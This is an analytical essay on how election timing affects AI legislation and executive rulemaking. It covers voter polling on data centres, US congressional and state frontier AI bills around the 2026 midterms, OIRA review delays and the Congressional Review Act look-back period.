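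Opponents in the March poll could choose several reasons, and 72 percent of them picked electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area when the pollsters mentioned no cost. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. Before the pollsters mentioned a cost, only 28 percent opposed the centre, far below Quinnipiac's figure, so initial opinion depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The drop in support is more informative because it happened within one poll. A safety rule might lose support in the same way if it visibly raised the price of something people use every month.

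In the March poll, 24 percent of adults supported a local data centre, and 77 percent of those supporters gave job creation as a reason. Fewer than one adult in five therefore backed a local data centre partly for the jobs. Meanwhile, 70 percent of adults expected advances in AI to reduce the number of jobs.

This weakens a company's threat to build in another state. A governor has reason to worry about the next election when a carmaker makes that threat about a factory, but if the project is a data centre, the governor may find that most people living near the site are relieved. The threat still works when a company can move its headquarters and well-paid staff, which matters more in California than in most states.

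More than half of midterm voters called data centres a major factor in their decision, although other issues mattered more, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their community, including in every Senate battleground. CBS News noted that most opponents had voted for Democrats. But the exit poll that ABC News published implies that about 54 percent of all voters backed Democrats for the House, so the same would probably be true of almost any large group.

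Most Republicans in the CBS poll also opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty counted for more than the data centre, at least in a national election. The issue may count for more in a county election or a primary, where voters can't choose by party alone.

### Measures that look costly and measures that look popular

A licence requirement would forbid companies to release certain models without government approval, and so could delay products that investors are waiting for. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74 percent of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency, although supporting an agency isn't the same as supporting licences. Few voters would reward a governor for a licence requirement, but the companies that would lose money know whom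 to blame. Licensing and mandatory release delays are therefore the measures politicians are most likely to postpone until after an election.

Limits on data centre construction imposed shortly before a vote could help a county official or governor whose voters have seen their bills rise. A president has more to lose from them, because voters tend to hold presidents responsible for the national economy and share prices. President Trump opposed any slowdown in construction throughout the 2026 campaign, even though 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He argued that a delay would help China.

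Disclosure laws such as SB 53 cost the largest companies little, so a rational company would not spend much to stop them. The attacks on Bores suggest that some investors expected the RAISE Act to lead to stricter laws, or wanted to discourage other states from passing similar ones. A governor may therefore face more opposition to a mild law than its requirements seem to justify.

Laws to protect children from chatbots and bans on AI-generated sexual images of real people probably win more votes than they lose. The victims are easy to picture, and a ban on such images costs most AI companies very little. The polling evidence is indirect. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent of adults wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads, and 45 percent wanted it to require a label. Only 11 percent wanted no rule, which suggests restrictions on fakes are widely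 popular.

Lawsuits against large AI companies also look attractive before an election, since 74 percent of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. An attorney general can file and announce a suit on the same day, but the company's costs and any weakness in the case may take years to appear. If voters' short memories matter as much as Nordhaus thought, there should be more lawsuits and deepfake bans in the months before an election, and more rules that delay products in the months after.

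## Passing AI laws before an election

Although a governor can hold back a rule alone, a bill needs enough legislators to find time for it and agree to vote on it, and an approaching election makes both harder.

### How an election slows a legislature

Members of Congress go home to campaign before an election, which leaves fewer days for lawmaking. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 working days that the US House and Senate still had in common as of 21 July 2026. To pass in that time, a bill would need a committee's approval, a vote in each chamber, and more votes if the chambers passed different texts. A shortage of days delays popular and unpopular bills alike, so a lack of new laws that autumn wouldn't prove that anyone was avoiding a costly rule. But leaders still choose which bills get the remaining days, and a bill that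 divides their own members is easy to leave out.

Members may also fear a recorded vote, because an opponent can put it in an advertisement. A vote for a strict AI rule may bring industry money into the race against them, and a vote against it may look careless to the many voters worried about AI. Leaders can protect their members by not scheduling the vote.

If a vote takes place, the same fear can produce a lopsided result. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms protect minors, but the House did not pass it. Leicht (2026) argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that no member wants to enter an election year with a vote against child safety on the record.

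An opposition that expects to gain seats has a further reason to stall. Suppose the governing party offers a compromise that the opposition values at 4 on some scale. The opposition thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning the election and then passing a law worth 10 to it. If it loses, it expects a law worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4,

and the opposition refuses the compromise unless it thinks the delay itself would do more than 2.4 worth of harm. The governing party could still get a deal by offering more, and it has a reason to, since it may soon be the minority. But a party that signs a compromise can no longer campaign on the other side's failure to act. Leicht thought Democrats were in this position in early 2026. They could probably get any available law on better terms from the next Congress, and in the meantime they could run against Republicans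 on AI.

### Bills that die with a parliament

Elections also set a deadline for unfinished bills. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but left much of that term's definition to later regulations. A House of Commons committee was still working on the bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and the Governor General, at his request, ended the parliamentary session. The bill lapsed as a result. The House could have revived it in a new session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before the House met again.

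The electoral calendar contributed to the bill's failure. Trudeau was leaving because his party faced a heavy defeat in an election due by October. But the bill was already in trouble after two and a half years in Parliament, where the government had no majority and critics complained that its definitions were vague.

Bills that the US Congress has not passed expire at the end of its two-year term, so any AI bill still pending in early January 2027 would have to start again in the new Congress.

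### Tax rises and environmental treaties

Researchers have measured electoral timing more carefully for austerity, meaning tax rises and cuts to welfare benefits. In *Electoral Cycles in Government Policy Making*, Strobl, Bäck and colleagues (2019) collected more than 1,200 such measures from thirteen Western European countries between about 1985 and 2005, mostly from country reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit writes for investors. They recorded whether each government introduced at least one measure in each month, then estimated how the chance of this changed as the next scheduled election approached. They compared each cabinet only with itself at other points in its term, which removes the effect of lasting differences between cabinets.

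The monthly chance of an austerity measure fell from 23 percent at the start of a term to 13 percent at the end. In a version that allowed the decline to curve, which fitted the data better, it fell from 19 percent to 8. A parliament that sits less often before an election should produce fewer measures of every kind, so Strobl and colleagues also controlled for the number of other tax and welfare measures in the same month. The decline in austerity remained. Governments were apparently avoiding unpopular measures as well as running out of time.

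The decline was steepest, at 34 percentage points, when a new prime minister led a minimal winning cabinet, one in which every governing party is needed for the majority. Such a cabinet can agree quickly and blame its predecessors for the cuts. The decline was only 10 points when there was no new prime minister and the government was either a minority or a coalition with more parties than it needed. The uncertainty around that figure ranged from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 3, so these governments may have had no cycle.

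The evidence for this exception is weaker than the evidence for the overall decline. The uncertainty range for the 24-point difference between the two kinds of government just includes zero. Neither the type of cabinet nor a new prime minister made a statistically significant difference alone. Their combined effect was no longer significant when Strobl and colleagues replaced cabinet type with other measures of difficult bargaining, such as the number of parties in government.

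If the exception is real, it is relevant to the United States, where a law usually needs the support of both chambers, 60 of the 100 senators and the president. Congress would then struggle to pass costly laws even early in a term, so there would be less lawmaking for an approaching election to suppress.

Treaties allow a different test because many countries face the same text. In *When does cooperation win and why*, Cazals and Sauquet (2013) studied the ratification of 48 global environmental treaties, on subjects such as fishing and hazardous waste, by 98 countries with competitive elections from 1976 to 1999. Their later published version covers 41 treaties and also reports electoral cycles in ratification. They measured time in days, whereas annual figures blur together the periods just before and just after an election.

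In the 2013 version, the richer countries of the OECD ratified at a rate 31 percent higher than usual between six and twelve months after an election. If 10 percent of the countries that had not yet ratified would normally do so in half a year, about 13 percent would do so in that half-year. Developing countries instead ratified at a rate 36 percent higher than usual in the six months before an election.

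Cazals and Sauquet attribute the contrast to differences in what countries lose and gain by ratifying. Ratifying can impose costs on a rich country's industries, and even a small group such as fishermen can disrupt a campaign by blocking harbours. Many treaties require less of poorer countries and may bring them aid or new technology, which their leaders can present to voters as a benefit.

The evidence is stronger for the poorer countries. They ratified faster over the whole year before an election, and the effect in the last six months grew to 45 percent when Cazals and Sauquet matched each country's elections to the body that ratifies its treaties. The result for richer countries appeared only after Cazals and Sauquet split the year following an election into halves. The split was reasonable because new governments take months to form, but it makes a chance finding more likely. A pause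 before elections is also less clear in the richer countries than the rush afterward.

Supporters of a costly AI law might therefore do better before an election if they attach it to something voters want. Advocates of overriding state AI laws had the same idea, and child safety was the obvious issue to choose.

### Congress before the 2026 midterms

Many AI companies wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which is called preemption, so that they would not have to follow different rules in each state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that autumn, and supporters of the executive order that followed regarded it as a stopgap until Congress acted. Because Congress had already failed to agree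 on AI in 2025, a year without a federal election, the midterms cannot fully explain what happened in 2026.

The White House tried again in March with an outline that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026), a news analysis on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, noted that most lawmaking in an election year is over by August. It reported that Lieu, a California Democrat helping to write his party's AI plans, thought Democrats should wait if they expected to win at least the House, because they would have more leverage the next year. It also gave the case for a deal in 2026, when Republicans might make concessions that they would refuse once in the minority.

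In the meantime, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrow bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The bill gave Democrats AI legislation they could support without giving up the states' power to regulate.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would override, for three years, state laws on developing AI models but leave alone laws on how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

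On 20 July President Trump met Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn about a package combining preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, but did not give it his final endorsement. Three days later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

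Two events then made AI safety more urgent. In July an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. On 10 September reporters learned that Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. Their sources considered it the only realistic chance of a law before the midterms, as LaCasse (2026) recounts in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would give companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

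The window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut" by 16 September, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. This procedure suits a crowded calendar because it lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote and with almost no debate, but any senator can block the bill by objecting. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

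Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As the Senate began its last week before the midterms, the only action still plausible was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

Politicians' explanations point to both the calendar and ordinary disagreement. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited the tight schedule and other priorities. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. He might well have said the same in a year without an election. Lieu's case for waiting is the clearest sign of electoral timing,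 because it depended on who would control the House in January.

### The bills that followed the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will control them from January 2027 (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Sixteen days after the vote, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, presented as a bipartisan bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had compared it with two other major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

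Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies. Independent organisations would evaluate models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent evaluators, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect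 after 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft, the July FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft would all have overridden at least some of them. ARI, an advocacy group that favours tighter regulation, had complained that the July bill would cancel state protections immediately while the federal replacement took years to build, and that it left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. ARI also said the override had no end date, though Roll Call reported in September that it would last three years.

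This change is what one would expect from Lieu's argument, since Democrats no longer had to trade away state laws for Republican support in the House. The power to block models is weaker evidence for his argument, because Senate negotiators had already put it in their draft before the election. The summer's incidents may have done more than the election to make the bills stricter. Waiting also lost the bills some Republican support. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, is not a sponsor of the new version, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

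Democrats still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, which they will not have on their own. In September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. That suggests he might veto a strict bill. Leicht expected him to sign a bipartisan compromise, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance in the 2028 presidential race. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect put into law what the administration was already doing.

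Leicht expected the opportunity to close again around late 2027, when presidential candidates would start campaigning on AI. If he is right, Congress has less than a year in which both parties might prefer passing a law to arguing about AI.

### What governors signed, and when

State legislatures passed frontier AI bills during this period, and some governors had to decide on them much closer to an election than others did.

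| Bill | Governor's decision | Months until the state next elected a governor | Could the governor run again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 26 | No |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | 14 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | 11 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | 4 | Yes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed by September 2026 | 2 | No |

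The table does not suggest that governors simply avoid AI rules as their own elections approach. That pattern would put vetoes near the bottom, but the only veto is at the top. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 while running for re-election.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 weeks before a presidential election, but he was not on the ballot, and the legislative calendar set the timing. In even-numbered years, a California governor has until 30 September to decide on bills that legislators pass at the end of their session. The Illinois constitution similarly gives legislators 30 days to send a passed bill to the governor, who then has 60 days to act. Legislators had passed SB 315 by early June, so before the November election Pritzker had to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature.

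New York governors have more time to act on a bill, because the legislature can take months to send it to them. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul used the time until December to negotiate a milder version.

Newsom was in his final term when he vetoed one bill and signed three others, so term limits cannot explain the difference. He may still have had electoral worries. Leicht described him as the leading moderate among likely Democratic candidates for 2028, and said he could not turn against AI without upsetting donors in California. That pressure was also present for all four decisions.

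SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down, but LaCasse notes that the two bills Newsom signed in 2026 did not. SB 813 creates a system of independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The other signed laws mainly require disclosure. The simplest explanation for the table is that governors signed mild bills and rejected a strict one.

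Electoral incentives could produce the same result, since a mild law may win more votes than it loses. Testing whether elections delay strict rules would require a case where a bill like SB 1047 reached a governor who was running for reelection that autumn. The closest case is Hochul's negotiation over the RAISE Act, but the election was 11 months away, and she could have asked for a milder bill because she wanted to match California's law.

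## Executive rules held back before elections and rushed after them

A president can delay a federal rule simply by asking his own officials to wait. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write much of the binding detail of federal regulation. Most of them answer to the president, so the White House can influence both what a rule requires and when it appears.

### How the White House reviews a rule

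An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and then publishes a revised final version. Before publishing either version, it must send any significant draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* explains. A draft is significant if, for example, it would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year or raise new legal or policy questions. OIRA's staff examine the agency's estimates of costs and benefits, circulate the draft to other agencies, and check that it fits the president's priorities.

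A 1993 order by President Bill Clinton gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule. The director of the budget office can extend the review once by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for an extension with no stated limit. OIRA can therefore get more time by asking the agency to request it, and some reviews have lasted for years.

The 90 days start only when the agency formally submits its draft. OIRA publishes the dates it receives each draft and finishes reviewing it, so anyone can calculate how long a review took. If White House officials ask an agency not to submit a draft, OIRA has no date to publish. Agencies and OIRA also discuss many drafts informally before submission, and they don't have to disclose the changes they make at that stage. In a U.S. congressional hearing transcript, a House member recalled asking OIRA's administrator for a list of rules under informal review,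 and said the administrator asked what the member was referring to.

The timing of the Unified Agenda, the government's list of rules that agencies are working on, gives outsiders another clue. The government normally publishes the list twice a year, but it did so only once in 2012, a presidential election year. The law firm Littler (2013) thought agencies had probably held the list back to avoid controversy during the campaign.

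### The 2012 election

President Barack Obama ran for re-election in November 2012. The next year, Curtis Copeland studied OIRA's reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that advises the government on its procedures. Reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, according to ACUS's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013). The number of reviews that took more than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

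Copeland interviewed 14 people at 11 departments and agencies whose rules had been delayed. Several told him that reviews had slowed because of concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the election. Their agencies had been told not to issue such rules unless they were absolutely necessary (for example, because a judge had set a deadline) or the agency could show that they were uncontroversial. These details come from Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013).

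Seven current and former officials gave The Washington Post similar accounts. Some agency staff had instructions to hold off submitting proposals for up to a year, according to the version of the story in The Japan Times (2013). A former EPA official said that only two managers there could send a major rule to the White House in 2012, and that as the election approached, word went out that the White House "was not anxious to review new rules" (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2013).

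One of the delayed rules required cleaner gasoline and less polluting vehicles, and critics in the oil industry warned that it would raise gasoline prices. It was ready in December 2011, but the administration didn't issue it until March 2013, according to CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election*. Voters notice gasoline prices more than most other costs, so an incumbent in a close race would especially want to postpone such a rule. A food safety rule that made importers check their foreign suppliers stayed under review from November 2011 to July 2013.

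The White House said that any delays until after the election were coincidental, and the budget office said that complex rules take time to get right. The interviews are good evidence against that explanation because they describe an instruction with specific exceptions, which slow work on difficult rules would not produce. But the interviewees had reasons to blame OIRA for their agencies' delays, and Copeland chose agencies that had experienced delays, so his 14 interviews can't show how common the instruction was.

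### How much of the delay came from the election

OIRA's averages can't measure the election's effect directly, because it records the length of a review only when the review ends. Suppose the office normally finishes 100 reviews in half a year, each lasting 50 days. Before an election it sets ten drafts aside and finishes the other 90 as usual, so the average stays at 50 days. After the vote it releases the ten, which have now waited 400 days each, along with 90 ordinary ones. The average becomes

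(90 × 50 + 10 × 400) / 100 = 85 days.

The average rises only after the election, even though the delay happened before it. The 140-day figure for early 2013 is therefore what one would expect if officials had held rules until the vote and then released them. Dudley, who directed George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, similarly warned about comparing averages from different years.

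The figures would look the same if OIRA had fallen behind and then caught up. Agency employees told Copeland that other agencies were taking longer to comment on drafts. They also said OIRA was reluctant to send weak drafts back, since it must publicly explain why it returns a rule. Several former OIRA officials pointed to a shrinking staff, and regulations had also become more complex.

OIRA's reviews remained slow long after the 2012 election. In March 2014, 16 months later, 14 rules had been under review for more than two years, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014). Concern about the campaign can't explain why those rules were still waiting. Howard Shelanski became administrator in mid-2013 and made reducing delays a priority. The number of reviews that had lasted more than a year fell from 51 in May to 27 in September, which suggests that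 management mattered too.

Some of the old reviews ended because agencies gave up on their proposals. Shaffer (2013), who worked for an environmental group that wanted the rules, pointed out in *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* that the EPA had withdrawn two proposals on toxic chemicals that OIRA had held for a long time. If the White House first held these proposals back because of the election, the delay would have deprived the public of the rules themselves, not just a year of their benefits.

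Review times did not jump in this way around earlier elections. The average review did not exceed 62 days in any year from 1994 to 2011, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, and Clinton and George W. Bush both ran for re-election in that period. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air pollution office under Bush, told the Post that agencies did not need formal permission to submit a rule at that time. There is strong evidence of motive for 2012, but it covers one White House and one election, so it doesn't show that American presidents regularly delay rules in this way.

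Formal review is only a small part of the time a rule takes. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* combined Copeland's figures with a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that the most expensive rules took about 2.5 years on average. OIRA's formal reviews took between 3 and 9 percent of that time in the five years examined, and averaged 5.8 percent, or about 53 days. In 2012 the share was 8 percent, or about 73 days, but the extra 20 days made little difference to a process that lasts more than two years.

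The Post's sources described a much longer wait, of up to a year before submission. It falls in the other 92 percent of the time, where outsiders cannot distinguish it from ordinary drafting. ACUS recommended that the agency, not OIRA, decide when to submit a draft, and that OIRA explain the delay to the public or return the rule if it has not finished within 180 days.

### Popular measures come out before the vote

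Governments may hurry measures that win votes. Schulze (2021), in *Policy Characteristics, Electoral Cycles, and the Partisan Politics of Climate Change*, studied climate policy in 29 democracies from 1990 to 2016. Governments adopted more soft measures, such as research grants, as an election approached, but adopted hard measures at a fairly steady rate throughout the term.

In an earlier paper in *The Politics of Climate Change Innovation*, Böhler and Schulze predicted that governments would hold back controversial climate measures before elections. The steady rate counts against that prediction. It also contrasts with the tax rises and benefit cuts that Strobl and colleagues studied, which became much rarer late in the term. One possible reason for the difference is that a carbon tax has some committed supporters, while hardly anyone campaigns to cut their own pension.

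Left-wing governments adopted more hard climate measures than centrist and right-wing ones, especially before elections, but not more soft ones. The steady average may therefore combine a rise in one group with a fall in the other. If left-wing governments went from four hard measures a year to five as an election approached, and an equal number of other governments went from four to three, the average would stay at four. Schulze's result fits List and Sturm's argument that politicians court the minority of voters who care most about an issue, provided that the voters who care most about climate are more likely to support the left.

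Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, so the American parallel would be a Democratic president who issues strict AI rules before an election and a Republican who prefers grants, pledges and voluntary programmes. The comparison is limited because Schulze studied climate policy as a whole, not executive rules in particular. Counting policies also can't show whether governments weakened their hard measures as the vote approached.

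### End-of-term rules

Once voters have chosen a new president, the outgoing administration has about eleven weeks left and no campaign to worry about, so officials finish as much as they can. *Shining a Light on the "Midnight Rule" Boogeyman* (Tanglis, 2016) reports that in presidential transitions since 1988, OIRA completed reviews of substantially more final rules than in the same months of other years. Critics call these midnight rules and argue that officials rush them through without proper review.

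Tanglis, who wrote the analysis for Public Citizen, tested this on rules with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. Rules that cleared OIRA in the transitions of 2000 and 2008 had taken 3.6 years to complete, compared with 2.8 years for those that cleared it at other times between 1999 and 2015. OIRA's final review took 47 days for the transition rules and 48 for the others. The Department of Energy began asking for comments on its January 2001 energy standard for washing machines in November 1994, although Representative Tim Walberg, a Republican who wanted to ban rules issued during transitions, had cited it as a rule written in less than five and a half months.

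Public Citizen generally favours regulation, but these figures make it unlikely that most end-of-term rules are hasty. They also fit an explanation Tanglis does not discuss, that officials held finished rules back until after the vote, which would make those rules take longer in total. The difference was large in 2000, when rules that cleared OIRA in the transition took 3.8 years and those that cleared it earlier that year took 2.0. In 2008 it was small, at 3.3 years to 3.2. A final deadline would also push officials to finish their oldest pending rules, so a longer total time doesn't show whether they waited deliberately or were just slow.

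Issuing a rule at the end of a term is risky because a successor can quickly undo it. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. In September 2024, two months before the election, the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden's term ended. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

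The Commerce Department did finish another AI rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it announced on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy from American companies. Firms had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the department, now under Trump, said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

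The chip rule is by definition an end-of-term rule. It is unclear whether the election delayed it, since officials had been adjusting chip controls for more than two years and would have wanted to finish before the handover anyway. The 2023 order was issued a year before an election, so it was not an end-of-term measure, but it still lasted less than 15 months. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, no matter how early in the term it was issued.

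### The deadline in 2028

An agency's finished rule is usually harder to remove than an executive order, because the next administration normally has to repeat the proposal and comment steps to repeal it. Export controls such as the chip rule are an exception, since agencies can skip those steps. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel a recent rule. Both chambers can vote to cancel it by simple majority, the Senate can't delay the vote with a filibuster, and the president then signs the cancellation. The agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

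Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most when a new president arrives with a friendly Congress. The Act therefore includes a look-back period, which gives the next Congress a fresh chance to cancel any rule sent to Congress during the last 60 working days of either chamber's annual session. Only days on which the chamber meets count, and the earlier of the two chambers' cut-off dates applies.

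Members spend much of an election year at home, so 60 working days can span half the year. Suppose the House meets on 13 days in July 2028, 14 in September, 9 in November and 12 in December, and not at all in August or October. That makes 48 days. The other 12 fall in June, and if the House meets four days a week, the look-back period begins around 10 June, almost five months before the election. In 2016, 2020 and 2024 the cut-off fell between mid-June and late August. Nobody knows the exact date until Congress finishes for the year, so a careful agency would aim to publish by the end of May.

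The other dates in the table come from counting backwards, assuming that OIRA takes its full 90 days for each of its two reviews, the public has 60 days to comment, and the agency needs six months to revise the rule.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Publish the final rule | End of May 2028 |
| Send the final draft to OIRA | Early March 2028 |
| Finish taking comments | Early September 2027 |
| Publish the proposed rule | Early July 2027 |
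| Send the first draft to OIRA | Early April 2027 |

This is fast by past standards. An agency that took 2.8 years, the average Tanglis calculated, would have had to start work in August 2025. Even if Congress passed a bill in early 2027 and gave the agency 18 months, as the draft SAFE AI Act does for most of its measures, the rules could appear in the autumn of 2028, well inside the look-back period. Rules that remove requirements may move faster, because in 2025 OIRA issued guidance on shortening the review of deregulatory actions, according to PEER (2025), a group that supports public employees on environmental issues.

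The look-back period probably gives an administration another reason to hold costly rules until after the election. Issuing one before June 2028 risks losing some votes but protects the rule from quick cancellation, while issuing it between June and the election risks the votes without that protection. If the rule isn't ready by spring, the administration loses little by waiting until after the November election, when it will also know whether its successor is likely to keep the rule. The look-back period should therefore reduce the number of costly rules issued in the summer and early autumn of a presidential election year, beyond any reduction caused by the campaign.

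### Trump's AI measures in 2026

Trump faced none of these deadlines in 2026, because a midterm election doesn't change the president. He also couldn't run again, so any electoral motive concerned his party's seats in Congress. The administration took several steps on frontier AI in the six months before the vote on 3 November.

| Date | What happened | Weeks before the midterms |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing AI models | 24 |
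| 2 June | Trump signed a similar order with a shorter review period | 22 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models | 21 |
| 1 August | Officials finished the voluntary testing framework but kept it secret | 13 |
| 29 September | Trump and company leaders signed a voluntary safety accord | 5 |

Trump cancelled the signing of an order that would have let the government examine the most capable models before release. He pulled out hours before the Oval Office ceremony, to which the White House had invited technology executives. He told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China, though the cancellation looks at first like electoral delay.

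Lobbying explains the cancellation of Trump's AI executive order better than fear of voters does. Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, persuaded the White House to cancel it, according to Semafor. OpenAI had supported the order, so the industry was divided. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that even most Republicans were worried about AI, so concern for voters gave Trump little reason to cancel. He might still have been thinking of the industry's campaign money, but it doesn't come up in any of the reported conversations.

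The delay also lasted only 12 days, whereas a government avoiding a costly rule before an election would have waited until November. Lobbyists seem to have changed the order's content more than its date. The May draft let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the June version cut this to 30 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

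The June order is voluntary for companies and rules out any mandatory licence. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned their clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that refuse to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Security was the immediate reason for the order. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in much of the world's software, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them.

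Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice, despite the order's promise.

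The withdrawal contradicts the idea that governments avoid disruptive measures before elections. It took products away from paying customers less than five months before a vote, and it was clear who was responsible. It is still a weak test of the theory, because it mainly hurt one company, which was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Few Republican candidates would lose votes over Anthropic's sales. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned that officials might use such discretion against companies they were clashing with. Concern about security, or hostility to Anthropic, explains the timing better than the electoral calendar.

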